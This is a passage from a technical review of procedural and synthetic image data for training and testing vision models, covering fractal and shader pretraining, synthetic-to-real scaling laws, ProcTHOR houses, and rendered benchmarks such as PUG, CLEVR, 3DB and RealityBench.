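Fractals helped on the smaller datasets, but less than photographs did, except on Omniglot, whose handwritten characters are thin strokes on a plain background, much like the fractals. On ImageNet, starting from fractals gave lower accuracy than starting from random weights. Fractals may not be the cause, because starting from Places, a set of scene photographs, also gave only 71.4%.

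Adding formulas helped more than adding pictures of each formula. Increasing the number of formulas from 16 to 1,000 raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 16.0 points, while increasing the number of pictures per formula from 16 to 1,000 raised it by 8.9 points. *Pre-training Vision Transformers with Very Limited Synthesized Images* (2023) found most of the pictures redundant and kept one per formula. *Scaling Backwards* (2024) found that 1,000 fractal images can work as well as the full million, or better.

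Kataoka and colleagues also tested which part of the network benefits from fractal training by keeping some layers fixed afterward and fine-tuning only the rest. Fixing the first two of five blocks lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 75.7% to 72.0%. Fixing four lowered it to 56.2%, and fixing all five lowered it to 24.7%. Early layers usually respond to edges and simple textures, and these evidently carry over from fractals to photographs much better than what the later layers learned.

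### Noise, dead leaves and 21,000 programs

Contrastive learning needs no classes at all. The program cuts two random crops from each image and alters their colours. It then trains the network to give the two crops similar features, and crops from different images dissimilar ones. If s⁺ is the similarity between matching crops and sⱼ the similarity to a crop from another image j, a common form of the loss is

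L = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(sⱼ/τ)) ]

where τ is a constant that controls how heavily the closest wrong matches count. The loss is small when a crop resembles its partner more than it resembles anything else.

Baradad, Wulff and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to See by Looking at Noise*, used this method to compare many kinds of abstract image. The "dead leaves" generator drops simple shapes of random size onto a canvas until they cover it. Another generator adds random wave patterns together, making broad waves stronger than fine ones in roughly the proportion found in photographs. They also gave StyleGAN, a generative AI model, random weights instead of training it on photographs, and chose these weights so that the output contained lines and streaks.

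A year later, in *Procedural Image Programs for Representation Learning*, Baradad, Chen and colleagues (2022) collected 21,000 shaders that people had posted on Twitter and the website Shadertoy. A shader is a short program that computes the colour of every pixel. These shaders produce moving patterns, from which the researchers took frames at different times. One graphics card renders almost a thousand images per second.

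The table gives the percent accuracy of a linear classifier on features from the same type of network. The last column averages four tests on medical and satellite images.

| Images used to train the features | ImageNet | Medical and satellite |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 4.4 | 54.3 |
| Dead leaves | 20.0 | 74.2 |
| FractalDB | 23.9 | 76.9 |
| Noise with statistics like those of photographs | 35.3 | – |
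| StyleGAN with random weights | 38.1 | 81.7 |
| Four of the 2021 generators together | 40.1 | – |
| Shaders | 30.3 | 80.8 |
| Shaders, blended | 44.8 | 84.1 |
| Places photographs | 55.6 | 84.2 |
| ImageNet photographs | 67.5 | 85.0 |

Features learned from blended shader images were two thirds as accurate as features learned from ImageNet. Baradad and colleagues say that the shaders closed 38% of the gap between procedural and real images, with Places as the real dataset. With ImageNet instead, the shaders closed 23% of the gap.

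Averaged over four tests on medical and satellite images, the blended shaders came within a point of ImageNet. This average understates the differences between the methods. In the 2021 study, which used a smaller network for this comparison, every method scored 74% on one of the tests, grading eye disease, including a classifier that saw only raw pixels.

Without blending, the shaders did worse than the untrained StyleGAN, and Baradad and colleagues suspect that the network took a shortcut. Each program has its own colours and shapes, so the network could separate most images by something as simple as the background. It failed only on images from the same program. During training with 1,000 shaders, it picked out the correct partner for a crop 12.5% of the time, compared with 92.2% for ImageNet. Blending averages six images from different programs, with random weights, which removes some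 of these easy cues. However, it lowered accuracy with StyleGAN's images from 38.1% to 31.7%, so it doesn't help with every kind of abstract image.

Adding programs raised accuracy more than adding images did, as the oatmeal problem would suggest. With the total fixed at 100,000 images, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of programs and was still rising at 21,000 programs. Rendering fresh images throughout training, which used 200 times as many images in all, raised ImageNet accuracy only from 44.8% to 45.2%.

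### Naturalism and diversity

The 2021 study concludes that good training images need both naturalism and diversity. An image is naturalistic in this sense if it shares certain structural properties with photographs, such as the balance of coarse and fine detail, the range of colours or the way contrast varies at different scales, even if it doesn't look like a photograph.

Making noise more like natural images improved the features that networks learned from it. In a test with 100 ImageNet categories and a smaller network, training on noise with a natural frequency spectrum gave 31% accuracy. Adding a more natural mix of colours raised this to 37%, and also matching the contrast at different scales raised it to 40%. An untrained network with random weights reached 21%, and one trained on photographs of the same categories reached 63%. Training on images from the game Minecraft, which do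 show scenes, gave 41%, no better than the best dead leaves images.

Baradad and colleagues also checked which measurements of a dataset predicted accuracy. The strongest predictor was FID, which measured each dataset's distance from ImageNet. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.85, so datasets more similar to photographs tended to train better features. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 with recall, the share of real images that fall within the range of generated ones, and −0.67 with precision, the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones.

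Realism appears harmful in those two figures because high precision nearly always came with low recall in these datasets. Computer graphics of a few simple objects, for instance, look fairly natural but cover very little of what photographs show. After correcting for recall, precision had a weak positive correlation with accuracy (0.22). The study therefore suggests that designers should seek both precision and recall, but give up some precision to gain recall if they can't have both.

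FID was a poor guide to the training value of rendered laboratory plates. It did better here, probably because these datasets differ from one another far more than three versions of the same plate do, and because FID relies on a network trained on ImageNet, which was also the test. When Baradad and colleagues trained features on one shader at a time in 2022, FID predicted accuracy only weakly. The best predictor was how much two crops of the same image differ, with a correlation of 0.46. In the 2021 study, more difference helped only up to a point, beyond which the crops had too little in common for the network to match them.

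### Real photographs as a lookup memory

A linear classifier's weights are still trained on real photographs. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Baradad and colleagues (2025), in *Separating Knowledge and Perception with Procedural Data*, kept photographs out of the weights. They trained a network on shader images, then used it to convert each labelled photograph into 384 numbers, which they stored in a database. To classify a new photograph, the system finds the most similar entries and takes their most common label. Deleting a photograph from the database removes all its influence, with no retraining. More than 99.4% of the ImageNet photographs could be deleted individually without changing any test prediction.

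To make the shader images more varied, the program groups the pixels of one image by colour, uses the groups as a stencil, and fills the stencil from two other images. The table shows the lookup method's accuracy, in percent, when the stencilled images are also blended.

| Images used to train the features | Flowers | Birds | Food | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 11.2 | 1.9 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
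| Shaders, stencilled and blended | 75.2 | 27.1 | 48.7 | 37.9 |
| Places photographs | 59.5 | 19.1 | 47.8 | 47.3 |
| ImageNet photographs | 83.4 | 55.2 | 64.5 | 68.9 |

Shader images gave better features than photographs of places for classifying flowers and birds. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that a network trained on Places uses capacity on associations that don't help with flowers. On ImageNet, the shader features scored 9 points below features learned from Places and 31 below features learned from ImageNet itself. When a linear classifier replaced the lookup, the gap to Places grew to 12 points.

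The medical results were stronger. Features from plain shader images matched or beat the best scores in the original MedMNIST paper on seven of the collection's ten medical image datasets. ImageNet features used in the same lookup are a fairer comparison. The shader features beat them on five datasets and did worse on the other five, with the largest deficits on three sets of organ scans. On one of these, the shader features scored 86.8% and the ImageNet features 94.3%.

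The features also worked well for judging which of two pictures is more like a third. The best shader-trained network agreed with people 82.4% of the time, against 83.3% for a network trained on Places. In a segmentation test, the main patterns in the best shader features explained 55.9% of the variation in human-drawn outlines, compared with 62.1% for Places, 36.7% for random weights and 19.4% for raw colours.

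But separating a bicycle from its background is easier than recognising it as one object. The shader-trained network gave the centre and the spokes of a wheel quite different features, while networks trained on photographs gave them similar ones. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used the lookup to label each part of an image, the shader features often matched a part to a similar-looking part of another object. Matching whole images produced the same kind of error. For a photograph of a weighing scale, the nearest match had similar-looking regions but showed a different kind of object.

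This failure follows from how the networks learn. Two crops of a dog photograph may show a nose and a paw, and training on many such photographs teaches a network that noses and paws go together. Shader images don't contain that information. Abstract images can teach a network to find edges, group regions that look alike and judge how similar two pictures are, but not what a dog looks like. However, except when completing dashed outlines, neither the shader-trained networks nor those trained on photographs reliably grouped simple dots and lines as people do.

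### Brackets before pictures

In *Can You Learn to See Without Images?*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) removed images from the first stage of training vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers. In a short warm-up, they skipped that step and fed the network sequences of properly nested brackets, such as ( [ ] ). There are 64 kinds of bracket, and each of the 128 opening and closing symbols has a fixed random list of numbers. The program hides half of the closing brackets. To fill them in, the network has to keep track of which brackets are still open. Normal training on photographs follows.

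The warm-up used 3.8 million sequences, equal to 1% of the number of training examples in the ImageNet run, and raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.5% to 79.2%. A network with the warm-up could also match the accuracy of one without it using 28% fewer image examples. This saves training time more than photographs, because the full run shows each photograph about 300 times.

The benefit seems to come from the nesting. On CIFAR-100, the warm-up raised accuracy from 68.5% to 72.0%. Warming up on the same symbols in random order gave 67.2%, and warming up on sequences that simply repeated themselves gave 66.4%. Nearly all the benefit came from the last third of the network. Keeping only those four layers from the warm-up gave 71.7%, while keeping only the first four gave 68.9%. Fractals had mostly helped the early layers, so the network appears to learn something different from brackets, perhaps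 a general way of relating distant parts of an input. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that a similar warm-up helps language models learn text and computer code.

Shinnick and colleagues also tried a warm-up with the same number of fractal images. It raised ImageNet accuracy to only 78.1% and lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy to 64.6%. However, they reset the layer that reads image patches after each warm-up. This discards some of what a network can learn from fractals but nothing it learned from brackets. After full ImageNet training and fine-tuning, the fractal warm-up did slightly better than the bracket warm-up on one of five datasets.

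### Fractals in 2026

Training a network to identify the formula that generated an image can leave it with features that are bad for finding similar images. Otake, Arakawa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FDSML* by fine-tuning networks to find other photographs of the same product. The top result was right 65.6% of the time for networks pretrained on FractalDB, compared with 70.4% for networks that started from random weights.

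Their solution uses the numbers behind each fractal in place of its class. For a fractal a and two others, the program compares the average values of their rules, and calls the closer one p and the other n. With d for the distance between two images in the network's features, the loss is

L = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + α)

so the network has to place a closer to p than to n by a margin α. Together with a more varied set of a million fractals, this raised the product score to 74.0%, against 79.1% for ImageNet photographs. For finding cars of the same model, the score rose from 56.2% to 78.4%, against 87.7% for ImageNet. The extra variety was useful only with the new loss. When a small vision transformer learned class names from the more varied fractals, its accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 81.2% to 77.5%.

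Otake and colleagues leave open whether these gains would last beyond a million images. Fractal datasets with class labels have exceeded that size. According to *FDIF* (2026), which applies formula-generated data to 3D medical scans, a vision transformer first trained on ExFractalDB-21K reached 83.8% accuracy on ImageNet after fine-tuning. This was close to the result from JFT-300M, a collection of about 300 million photographs, though ExFractalDB-21K has only about a fourteenth as many images. But the fine-tuning used ImageNet's labelled photographs, so the network could have learned what dogs look like at that stage.

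Tasks that depend on matching need that last step less. In *SimpleProc*, Ma, Raistrick and Deng (2026) used images of smooth abstract shapes with simple bumps and textures to train networks for multi-view stereo, which estimates depth from several photographs of the same scene. Networks trained on 352,000 of these images performed about as well as the best existing model, and better on some benchmarks. That model had been trained on more than 692,000 images from hand-picked sources.

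## How much more synthetic data helps: measured learning curves

Once a generator works, a developer can always render more images, so the difficulty is knowing when to stop. In stereo matching, adding image pairs stopped helping at around 1,000 for one dataset but still helped beyond 100,000 for another. A learning curve, which plots error against the number of training images, can show early on whether more images are likely to help. In *A Scaling Law for Syn2Real Transfer*, Mikami, Fukumizu and colleagues (2021) found a simple formula for such curves.

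They rendered images in BlenderProc with the recipe from the 2020 BOP challenge, each showing about ten objects from a library of about 170. They trained networks on 1,000 to 64,000 of these images to detect, segment or name objects, or to estimate which way surfaces face. They then gave each network new output layers and fine-tuned the whole network on 1% of a real dataset, which was roughly 12,000 photographs from ImageNet, 1,000 from COCO (a set for object detection) or 200 from ADE20K (a set for segmentation). The number of training steps was fixed for each pretraining task, so a larger set gave the network more distinct images but no extra training.

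### A curve with a floor

The errors on real photographs mostly followed

error ≈ D · n^(−a) + C

where n is the number of renders. D sets the size of the part of the error that more renders can remove, and a sets how fast that part shrinks. C is the transfer gap, the error that remains however many renders are added. Error here means one minus the usual score, so an accuracy of 70% is an error of 0.30. In a further test with object detection as the pretraining task, the law still held at 1.28 million renders.

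With made-up values of D = 0.48, a = 0.2 and C = 0.30, the error with 64,000 renders is 0.48 × 0.109 + 0.30, or about 0.35. Using 20 times as many renders, 1.28 million, lowers it to about 0.33. A better generator that lowers C to 0.25 brings the error down to about 0.30 with the original 64,000. If C stayed at 0.30, reaching an error of 0.31 would take about 255 million renders, and the error would stay above 0.30 however many were added.

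### More images or a better generator

A developer can estimate C before paying for a very large dataset. Mikami and colleagues trained on seven set sizes, doubling from 1,000 to 64,000, and looked for the values that minimise

Σ (log(measured error) − log(D · n^(−a) + C))²

Suppose the errors at 1,000, 8,000 and 64,000 renders are 0.421, 0.380 and 0.353. The first eightfold increase lowered the error by 0.041 and the second by 0.027, about two thirds as much. If each further eightfold increase brings two thirds of the previous gain, the remaining gains add up to 0.027 × 0.66 / (1 − 0.66), or about 0.05, so the error levels off at a C of about 0.30. A developer could then reach an error of 0.32 with about 8 million renders, but reaching 0.28 would require changing the generator, the network or the number of real photographs.

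This estimate is sensitive to small changes in the measured errors. If the last error had by chance been 0.358 instead of 0.353, the same calculation would put C at 0.33, and the developer would wrongly give up on reaching 0.32. Mikami and colleagues had a similar problem, because quite different pairs of D and a gave nearly identical curves. They fixed D at 0.48, a typical value across their experiments, and fitted only a and C. Even then, a few measured errors on ADE20K were below the fitted C, which shouldn't happen if C is a true floor.

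Measuring learning curves also takes a lot of computing. The whole study used about 1,700 GPU-days, including 1,300 for pretraining and 200 for rendering.

### Photographs lower the floor too

The fuller version of the law includes s, the number of real images used for fine-tuning:

error = d · (g + n^(−a)) · s^(−b)

Here b sets how fast real images reduce the error, g is the part of the bracket that more renders can't remove, and d sets the overall scale. If s is fixed, this becomes the simpler law with D = d · s^(−b) and C = d · g · s^(−b). The transfer gap therefore depends on the number of real images as well as the generator.

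Mikami and colleagues fitted this version to networks fine-tuned on 2% to 64% of ImageNet and got a = 0.544, b = 0.322, g = 0.478 and d = 41.8. With these values, doubling the number of photographs cuts the error by 20%, while going from 1,000 renders to an unlimited number cuts it by less than 5%. The benefit of more renders is small here, but they were made with an existing recipe designed for a different purpose, and the researchers expect larger gains on tasks such as optical flow.

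Because the law multiplies the two effects, enough photographs can correct any errors the network learned from renders. Some earlier theories add the effects instead. They describe networks whose pretrained layers stay frozen, so errors from pretraining remain.

The product form also implies that the ratio between two generators' errors should stay the same as photographs are added. The experiment on small factory parts doesn't fit that prediction. Without photographs, the shortfall from a perfect mAP@50 was 7.5 points with hand-made textures and 4.9 with random materials, but with ten photographs it fell to 1.3 and 1.2. The experiment isn't a fair test of the law, because it used a different kind of score and only a handful of photographs, but it is a reason not to rely on the law when there are very few real images.

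### What lowered the transfer gap

Mikami and colleagues compared ResNets, a standard family of image networks, with 18 to 152 layers. With no change to the renders, C fell roughly as a power of the network's size. Better networks had narrowed the gap in street scenes in the same way.

The researchers also switched four kinds of variety on and off in the generator. C fell when images showed up to ten objects instead of one, when lamps varied, and when walls and floors had random materials instead of a single carpet texture. But it rose when the objects had textures. Mikami and colleagues suspect that the network can tell textured objects apart by their surfaces, so it has less need to learn their shapes.

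That explanation is plausible, but the two sets differed in more than texture. The untextured set contained only the 58 industrial parts in the library, while the textured set contained every object. The industrial shapes may have been better training material.

*Does Feasibility Matter?* (2025) found a similar pattern with images edited by a generative AI model. It added up to five edited images for each original in a set of real aircraft photographs. New backgrounds improved classification at every ratio. New colours or textures on the aircraft helped slightly in small numbers, but accuracy declined as more were added.

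### Variety slows learning

More variety usually lowered C, but it also lowered a, so the error took more images to approach its floor, presumably because a network that has to cope with more kinds of image needs more examples. A small trial can therefore lead to choosing the wrong generator. The table shows two invented generators, both with D = 0.48. The narrow one has a = 0.4 and C = 0.32, and the varied one has a = 0.2 and C = 0.28.

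| Renders | Error, narrow generator | Error, varied generator |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.350 | 0.401 |
| 64,000 | 0.326 | 0.332 |
| 1.28 million | 0.322 | 0.309 |

Even at 64,000 renders, the narrow generator looks better. Many stereo-matching ablations used 5,000 pairs per setting, so they could similarly have understated the value of some kinds of variety.

The evidence for slower learning depends on fixing *D*. If variety changes *D*, the difference would wrongly appear as a change in *a*. Mikami and colleagues argue that *D* depends mainly on the fine-tuning task, which would make it safe to compare generators on one task. By the same argument, a single *D* for ImageNet, COCO and ADE20K is hard to justify, so it's better not to compare values of *a* between those datasets.

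The theory behind the law is also narrower than the experiments. Mikami and colleagues prove an upper limit of the same product form on the error, but only for a simple two-layer network that predicts a number. The proof assumes that the pretraining and fine-tuning images come from the same distribution and only their labels differ, so it covers neither the appearance gap nor the content gap. The fits also assume that a perfect model would make no errors, so mistakes in a benchmark's labels would count towards C.

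### Testing the law on transformers

That study used only ResNets, while most large models today are transformers. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, refitted the law to a transformer, though on text rather than images. He took 15 versions of a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, saved at different points in its pretraining, and fine-tuned each on varying amounts of data from five datasets.

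The exponent for pretraining was similar across the datasets, from 0.61 to 0.76, while the transfer gap ranged from 0.17 for mathematics papers to 2.57 for an invented encyclopedia. More pretraining therefore helped at about the same rate everywhere, but its eventual benefit differed greatly. The gap was smaller for a cat's genome (0.55) than for a statistics textbook (1.31), probably because the genome has little structure that a model can learn, so the gap isn't a simple measure of how different two datasets are. Barnett changed the target dataset but not the pretraining data, so he didn't test whether more varied pretraining data slows learning.

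*Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of language transformers, found that pretraining effectively multiplies the amount of fine-tuning data. This also suggests that the two effects multiply rather than add.

### Counting houses instead of images

Mikami and colleagues rendered each scene from ten camera positions, so n = 64,000 images came from only 6,400 scenes, and they used the same object library throughout. Their C is therefore the floor for that library, and the curves can't show how much new objects would have lowered it.

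Deitke, VanderBilt and colleagues (2022), in *ProcTHOR*, measured the amount of training data by the number of houses instead. They trained simulated robots to find a named type of object, such as a television, using only camera images. They stopped training each robot once it succeeded in 80% of its training attempts, then tested it in homes it had never seen. The table shows the percentage of test attempts that succeeded.

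| Training houses | RoboTHOR | AI2-iTHOR | ArchitecTHOR | HM3D (scans of real homes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.5 | 28.7 | 11.3 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 20.9 | 42.0 | 18.6 | 10.4 |
| 1,000 | 33.1 | 53.0 | 17.2 | 4.7 |
| 10,000 | 44.5 | 64.9 | 27.0 | 9.7 |

RoboTHOR and AI2-iTHOR are simulated homes from the same family of simulators as the training houses. On both, each tenfold increase in the number of training houses added 11 to 13 points, with no sign of levelling off. In the scans of real homes, 10,000 houses did no better than 100. Fine-tuning on scanned homes helped far more, raising the full ProcTHOR model's success there from 9% to 53%. Because the test measures navigation, this large apparent transfer gap may not come from perception. A robot can recognise everything it sees and still fail because it explores badly.

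Houses from the same generator had a very different effect on point tracking, where 1,000 of them helped no more than ten. This is probably because a new house added no new kind of motion, whereas a new floor plan gives a robot searching for a television a new problem to solve.

More recent studies have trained transformers that answer questions about videos. In *SIMS-V*, Brown, Ray and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one on questions about simulated walks through ProcTHOR houses and tested it on real videos. Its score rose from 36.0 to 42.5 with 5,000 questions, but only to 44.4 with 25,000. At every dataset size, asking only about distances, directions and the order in which objects appear worked better than copying the test's mixture of question types. In *Scaling Spatial Reasoning in MLLMs through Programmatic Data Synthesis*, Zhi, Huang and colleagues (2025) report significant gains from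 more diverse scenes, although their data include scans of real rooms.

Adding objects may help more, but clean tests are hard to find. In *SimScale* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026), AI agents write procedural generators for objects such as mugs, and a robot learns to handle the objects in simulation. With 10 objects and 1,000 recorded movements per task, the robot's average score on real objects was 57.6%. With 160 objects and 16,000 movements, it scored above 96% on all three tasks. However, Dai and colleagues always used 100 movements per object and trained for longer on the largest set, so more movements or longer training could also explain some or all of the gain.

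MegaSynth, the dataset of rooms filled with abstract shapes, provides the clearest comparison between quantity and design. Jiang and colleagues used it to train a transformer that reconstructs a scene from 32 pictures and draws it from new viewpoints. They measured image quality in decibels (dB), where a 3 dB gain roughly halves the squared error. Going from 100,000 to 700,000 scenes added 0.35 dB. Controlling the generator's random choices more carefully had added 1.5 dB, and training on its exact geometry labels another 2.0 dB. Training runs without those labels failed partway through, which may exaggerate the labels' benefit. The test scenes were also rendered.

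In a separate test on real scenes, Jiang and colleagues added different synthetic datasets to the same real training videos. Adding a million Kubric scenes left image quality almost unchanged, at 18.28 dB compared with 18.31 dB without them. Adding the 700,000 MegaSynth scenes raised it to 19.58 dB.

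## Generated scenes as tests of perception models

A program that renders training images can also render test images, which makes it easier to find out why a model fails. If a classifier recognises an elephant photographed on a road but misses one in a museum, the cause could be the museum, the light, the pose or the animal. A generator can put the same elephant in the same pose in both places. Hofmeijer and colleagues point out that researchers have explored synthetic data much less for testing than for training.

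### Changing one factor

To test a factor such as light or viewpoint, split the generator's random numbers into the factor k and everything else, r. The tester renders the same scenes with two values of k and compares the model's accuracy A:

effect of the change = A(k₁, r) − A(k₀, r)

Since r is the same on both sides, the objects and their arrangement can't explain the difference.

*PUG* (2023) presents several test sets rendered in Unreal Engine, a game engine. One has 88,328 images of objects from 151 ImageNet categories and varies a single factor at a time. The table shows the percentage of images that each of five classifiers labeled correctly.

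| Model | ImageNet photographs | Camera circles the object | Size varies | Background varies | Light varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.5 | 38.1 | 35.7 | 29.5 | 13.6 |
| Swin | 83.6 | 56.0 | 52.9 | 42.0 | 19.1 |
| ViT, large | 85.8 | 52.2 | 46.4 | 34.6 | 8.9 |
| DINOv2 | 84.5 | 45.6 | 43.1 | 30.9 | 6.1 |
| CLIP, large | 72.8 | 52.3 | 50.6 | 33.0 | 4.3 |

ResNet-50's accuracy is 24.5 points lower when the light varies than when the camera circles the object. Both tests use the same renderer, so the difference should come from the factor being varied. Its size also depends on how far the designers varied each factor, since a narrower range of brightness would have made the light test easier. The 67.9-point drop from photographs to varied light is much harder to interpret, because the images also changed from real to rendered.

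Accuracy on photographs predicted these scores poorly. CLIP scored 9 points lower than ResNet-50 on photographs but 14 points higher when the camera moved.

### CLEVR and the clues it removed

Early tests that asked models questions about photographs were seriously flawed because models could answer some questions without looking. For example, people tend to ask what covers the ground when there is snow on it, so a model could guess "snow". *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) introduced a test that removes most of these clues. The name refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching.

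Each CLEVR image shows three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders in two sizes, two materials and eight colours. Every question is also written as a small program. For example, the program for "How many red things are there?" takes all the objects, keeps the red ones and counts them. Running the program on the generator's list of objects gives the answer. The generator avoids questions that are ambiguous or have needless steps, and discards other questions until the possible answers to each type are about equally common.

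To check whether the questions still contained clues to their answers, Johnson and colleagues trained a network on the questions alone. It named colours correctly about one time in eight, no better than guessing. It scored 60% on whether an object was present, compared with 50% for guessing. This may be because a longer description, such as "large red cube", is less likely to match anything.

In another experiment, cubes in the training images came in four of the eight colours and cylinders in the other four, and the test images swapped the two palettes. The best network's accuracy at naming the colours of cubes and cylinders fell from 85% to 51%. Its accuracy on spheres, which came in all eight colours in both sets, hardly changed. The network had therefore learned which colours go with which shapes, a shortcut that a test set with the same palettes as the training images would not have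 revealed.

These networks date from 2016. Johnson and colleagues warned against treating a high CLEVR score as a goal. A program written specifically for CLEVR's few shapes and colours might score well but be useless on photographs.

One of the *PUG* test sets breaks a hard question into steps to show why a model fails. A model that can't tell "an elephant on the left and a camel on the right" from the reverse may not understand left and right, or may not recognise a camel. The test starts with the background, then adds one animal, then its position, then a second animal. When two captions differed only in left and right, so that guessing would score 50%, ten image-text models chose correctly 47–52% of the time for one animal and 53–56% for two.

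### Searching for failures

A tester who doesn't know which factor makes a model fail can have a program search for it. Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) released *3DB*, a tool that renders objects under many combinations of pose, background, texture and zoom, and records where a model fails. They used it to test ResNet-18, a small ImageNet classifier.

The network recognised a coffee mug less often when the inside was visible. Leclerc and colleagues suspected this was because mugs in the training photographs usually contain coffee, so they wrote code to render the mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee inside. The network's prediction stayed the same for every mixture at only 20.7% of viewpoints. It was most likely to predict "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee, and adding water or milk shifted its predictions towards labels such as "bucket" and "cup".

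The search also found failures caused by combinations of factors. The network usually recognised an orange at double zoom, but not in front of one particular mountain scene. Testing zoom and background separately would miss this failure, because the average accuracy in each test would look acceptable.

*LychSim* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer simulator that rearranges artist-made scenes according to rules. It can produce unusual viewpoints, heavily hidden objects, crowded scenes and groups of similar objects. It also records how much of each object is hidden or outside the picture, which people can only guess at in a photograph.

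Ma and colleagues used the simulator to look for viewpoints from which the Segment Anything Model fails. A program picks camera positions around an object, measures the overlap between the model's outline and the true one, and learns to pick positions where the overlap is small. It found failures even on common objects in simple scenes. Because the program searches for failures, its results can't show how often they would happen in ordinary use.

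### Spatial reasoning in 2026

Several recent tests use generated scenes to examine models that take both images and text. *Same Space or Not* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can find which of four views of a room has something changed in it. Its 1,000 questions use rooms from seven sources, including Infinigen Indoors and ProcTHOR. *SYNCR* (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can combine information from two to four simulated videos. *StateSight* (Lin, 2026) uses simple diagrams, such as a tower of cubes in which some cubes are hidden.

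| Test | Task | Best model tested | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same Space or Not | Find the altered view | GPT-6 Astra Pro, 39.7% | 83.3% |
| SYNCR | Average of eight video tasks | GPT-6 Astra, 64.5% | 89.5% |
| StateSight | Find the opposite face of a folded cube | GPT-5.5, 59.3% | 80.8% |
| StateSight | Count the cubes in a tower | GPT-5.5, 33.3% | 68.8% |
| StateSight | Count the connected regions in a grid | GPT-5.5, 28.3% | 64.3% |

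The StateSight scores probably understate what current models can do. Lin tested GPT-5.5 with its reasoning switched off and images at low detail, and stronger models have come out since.

Scores also vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In SYNCR, GPT-6 Astra ordered shuffled clips perfectly, as people did, but identified the fastest-moving object only 20% of the time, compared with 68% for people and 25% for guessing. In Same Space or Not, GPT-6 Astra Pro found 92.1% of the changes in which two objects swapped places, but only 27.2% of those in which an object moved and 7.2% of those in which one rotated. People found 76.0% of the rotations.

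A score of 7.2% is far below the 25% expected from guessing. Many questions include an unchanged view that looks odd, for instance because a basketball visible in the other views is outside the frame. Models tend to choose this decoy. Cao and colleagues also checked the models' explanations. When they counted only correct answers with valid explanations, GPT-6 Astra Pro's overall score fell from 39.7% to 34.9%.

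### The factor or the rendering

A model can fail on a rendered image because the tested condition is hard or because the image looks artificial. The basic control is to render the same objects in easy conditions. If the model does as well on these images as on photographs, the rendering alone is not the problem, and a drop in performance in harder conditions probably comes from the condition being tested.

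Leclerc and colleagues ran this control by rendering each object in a simple pose on a white background. ResNet-18 recognised the rendered banana 96.8% of the time, compared with 82.0% for ImageNet photographs of bananas. For the bowl the figures were 17.5% and 84.0%, and for the mug 13.4% and 42.0%. Failures on bananas in busy scenes can reasonably be attributed to the scenes, but the network usually failed to recognise the bowl and mug even on a white background. The mug was therefore an awkward choice for the experiment with liquids, although comparisons between liquids still keep the renderer fixed.

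The texture test used a stricter control, counting only renders that the network had classified correctly with the original surface. Covering the objects in these renders with animal skins, such as zebra or crocodile, cut accuracy by 90–95%. The network's new answers usually matched the texture better than the shape.

During development, Cao and colleagues ran a different control, replacing the decoy with a clear frontal view of the unchanged room. GPT-6 Astra Pro then found every deleted or swapped object, and its score on moved objects rose from below 30% to above 60%. The model can evidently recognise what these renders show, so much of its difficulty must come from relating one viewpoint to another. The researchers did not report this control for rotation, on which the model did worst.

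A control test on easy renders can miss rendering flaws that appear only when the tested factor is present. For example, simulated metal might look convincing in soft light but wrong under a bright lamp, and the tester would then attribute the model's errors to the lamp instead of the rendering. Ruling this out requires real photographs taken with and without the bright lamp.

### Repeating the tests with real objects

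Leclerc and colleagues tested whether a network's failures on renders carry over to photographs by building a 3D copy of a real studio. For each of several objects, they picked five renders that ResNet-18 classified correctly and five that it got wrong, then arranged the real object to match each render and photographed it. The network's results on the photograph and the render matched in 85% of cases. Because half the renders were failures, about 50% would have matched if the two results were unrelated. Agreement was lower for metallic objects such as a hammer and a drill, whose reflections are difficult to reproduce.

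*BYO-Eval* (2025) had image-text models count one to eight chess pieces in rendered images and in matched photographs. Most models performed similarly on both. But counting pieces on a board is a simple, structured task, so this result is weak evidence about scenes with complicated materials.

Other studies compare whole rankings. Borsukiewicz and colleagues argue that a synthetic test doesn't have to reproduce real scores, but must at least put models in the same order. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. If dᵢ is the difference between model i's places in the two rankings of n models, and there are no ties, then

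ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Identical rankings give ρ = 1. If only the last two of four models swap places, Σ dᵢ² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

*RealityBench* (Perrault, Takiar and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most direct comparisons of model performance on rendered scenes and real photographs. Its renders show rooftop solar installation and vehicle repair as a phone would photograph them, with blur, noise and compression. The study tested 22 models on both kinds of image with three matched questions: what a tape measure reads, which side of a car is visible and how badly a car is damaged. The rank correlations between results on renders and photographs ranged from 0.63 to 0.79, with the lowest for damage. Tape reading was the hardest task on both. On renders, the best models read the tape to within an eighth of an inch only 36% of the time.

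In the renders, models also misjudged 75% of upright tape measures as tilted. Most models made this error more often when the camera was tilted, which suggests that they judged the tape against the edges of the picture instead of the solar panel. The real photographs tested only the reading of tapes, so it is unknown whether models also make this error on real images.

Ghazanfari and colleagues ranked 17 open-weight models on SYNCR's simulated tasks and compared their average scores with their results on two real-video tasks. The correlations were 0.86 and 0.92, or 0.78 and 0.87 after adjusting for model size. As they acknowledge, a model that is better at video in general would do better on both simulated and real videos, so the correlations don't show that the simulated tasks measure the specific skills they were designed for.

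A high correlation is also easier to get when the models differ widely in performance. A developer choosing between two leading models has a harder comparison to make. Among the best optical flow models, for example, scores on the old benchmarks stopped predicting results on real video.

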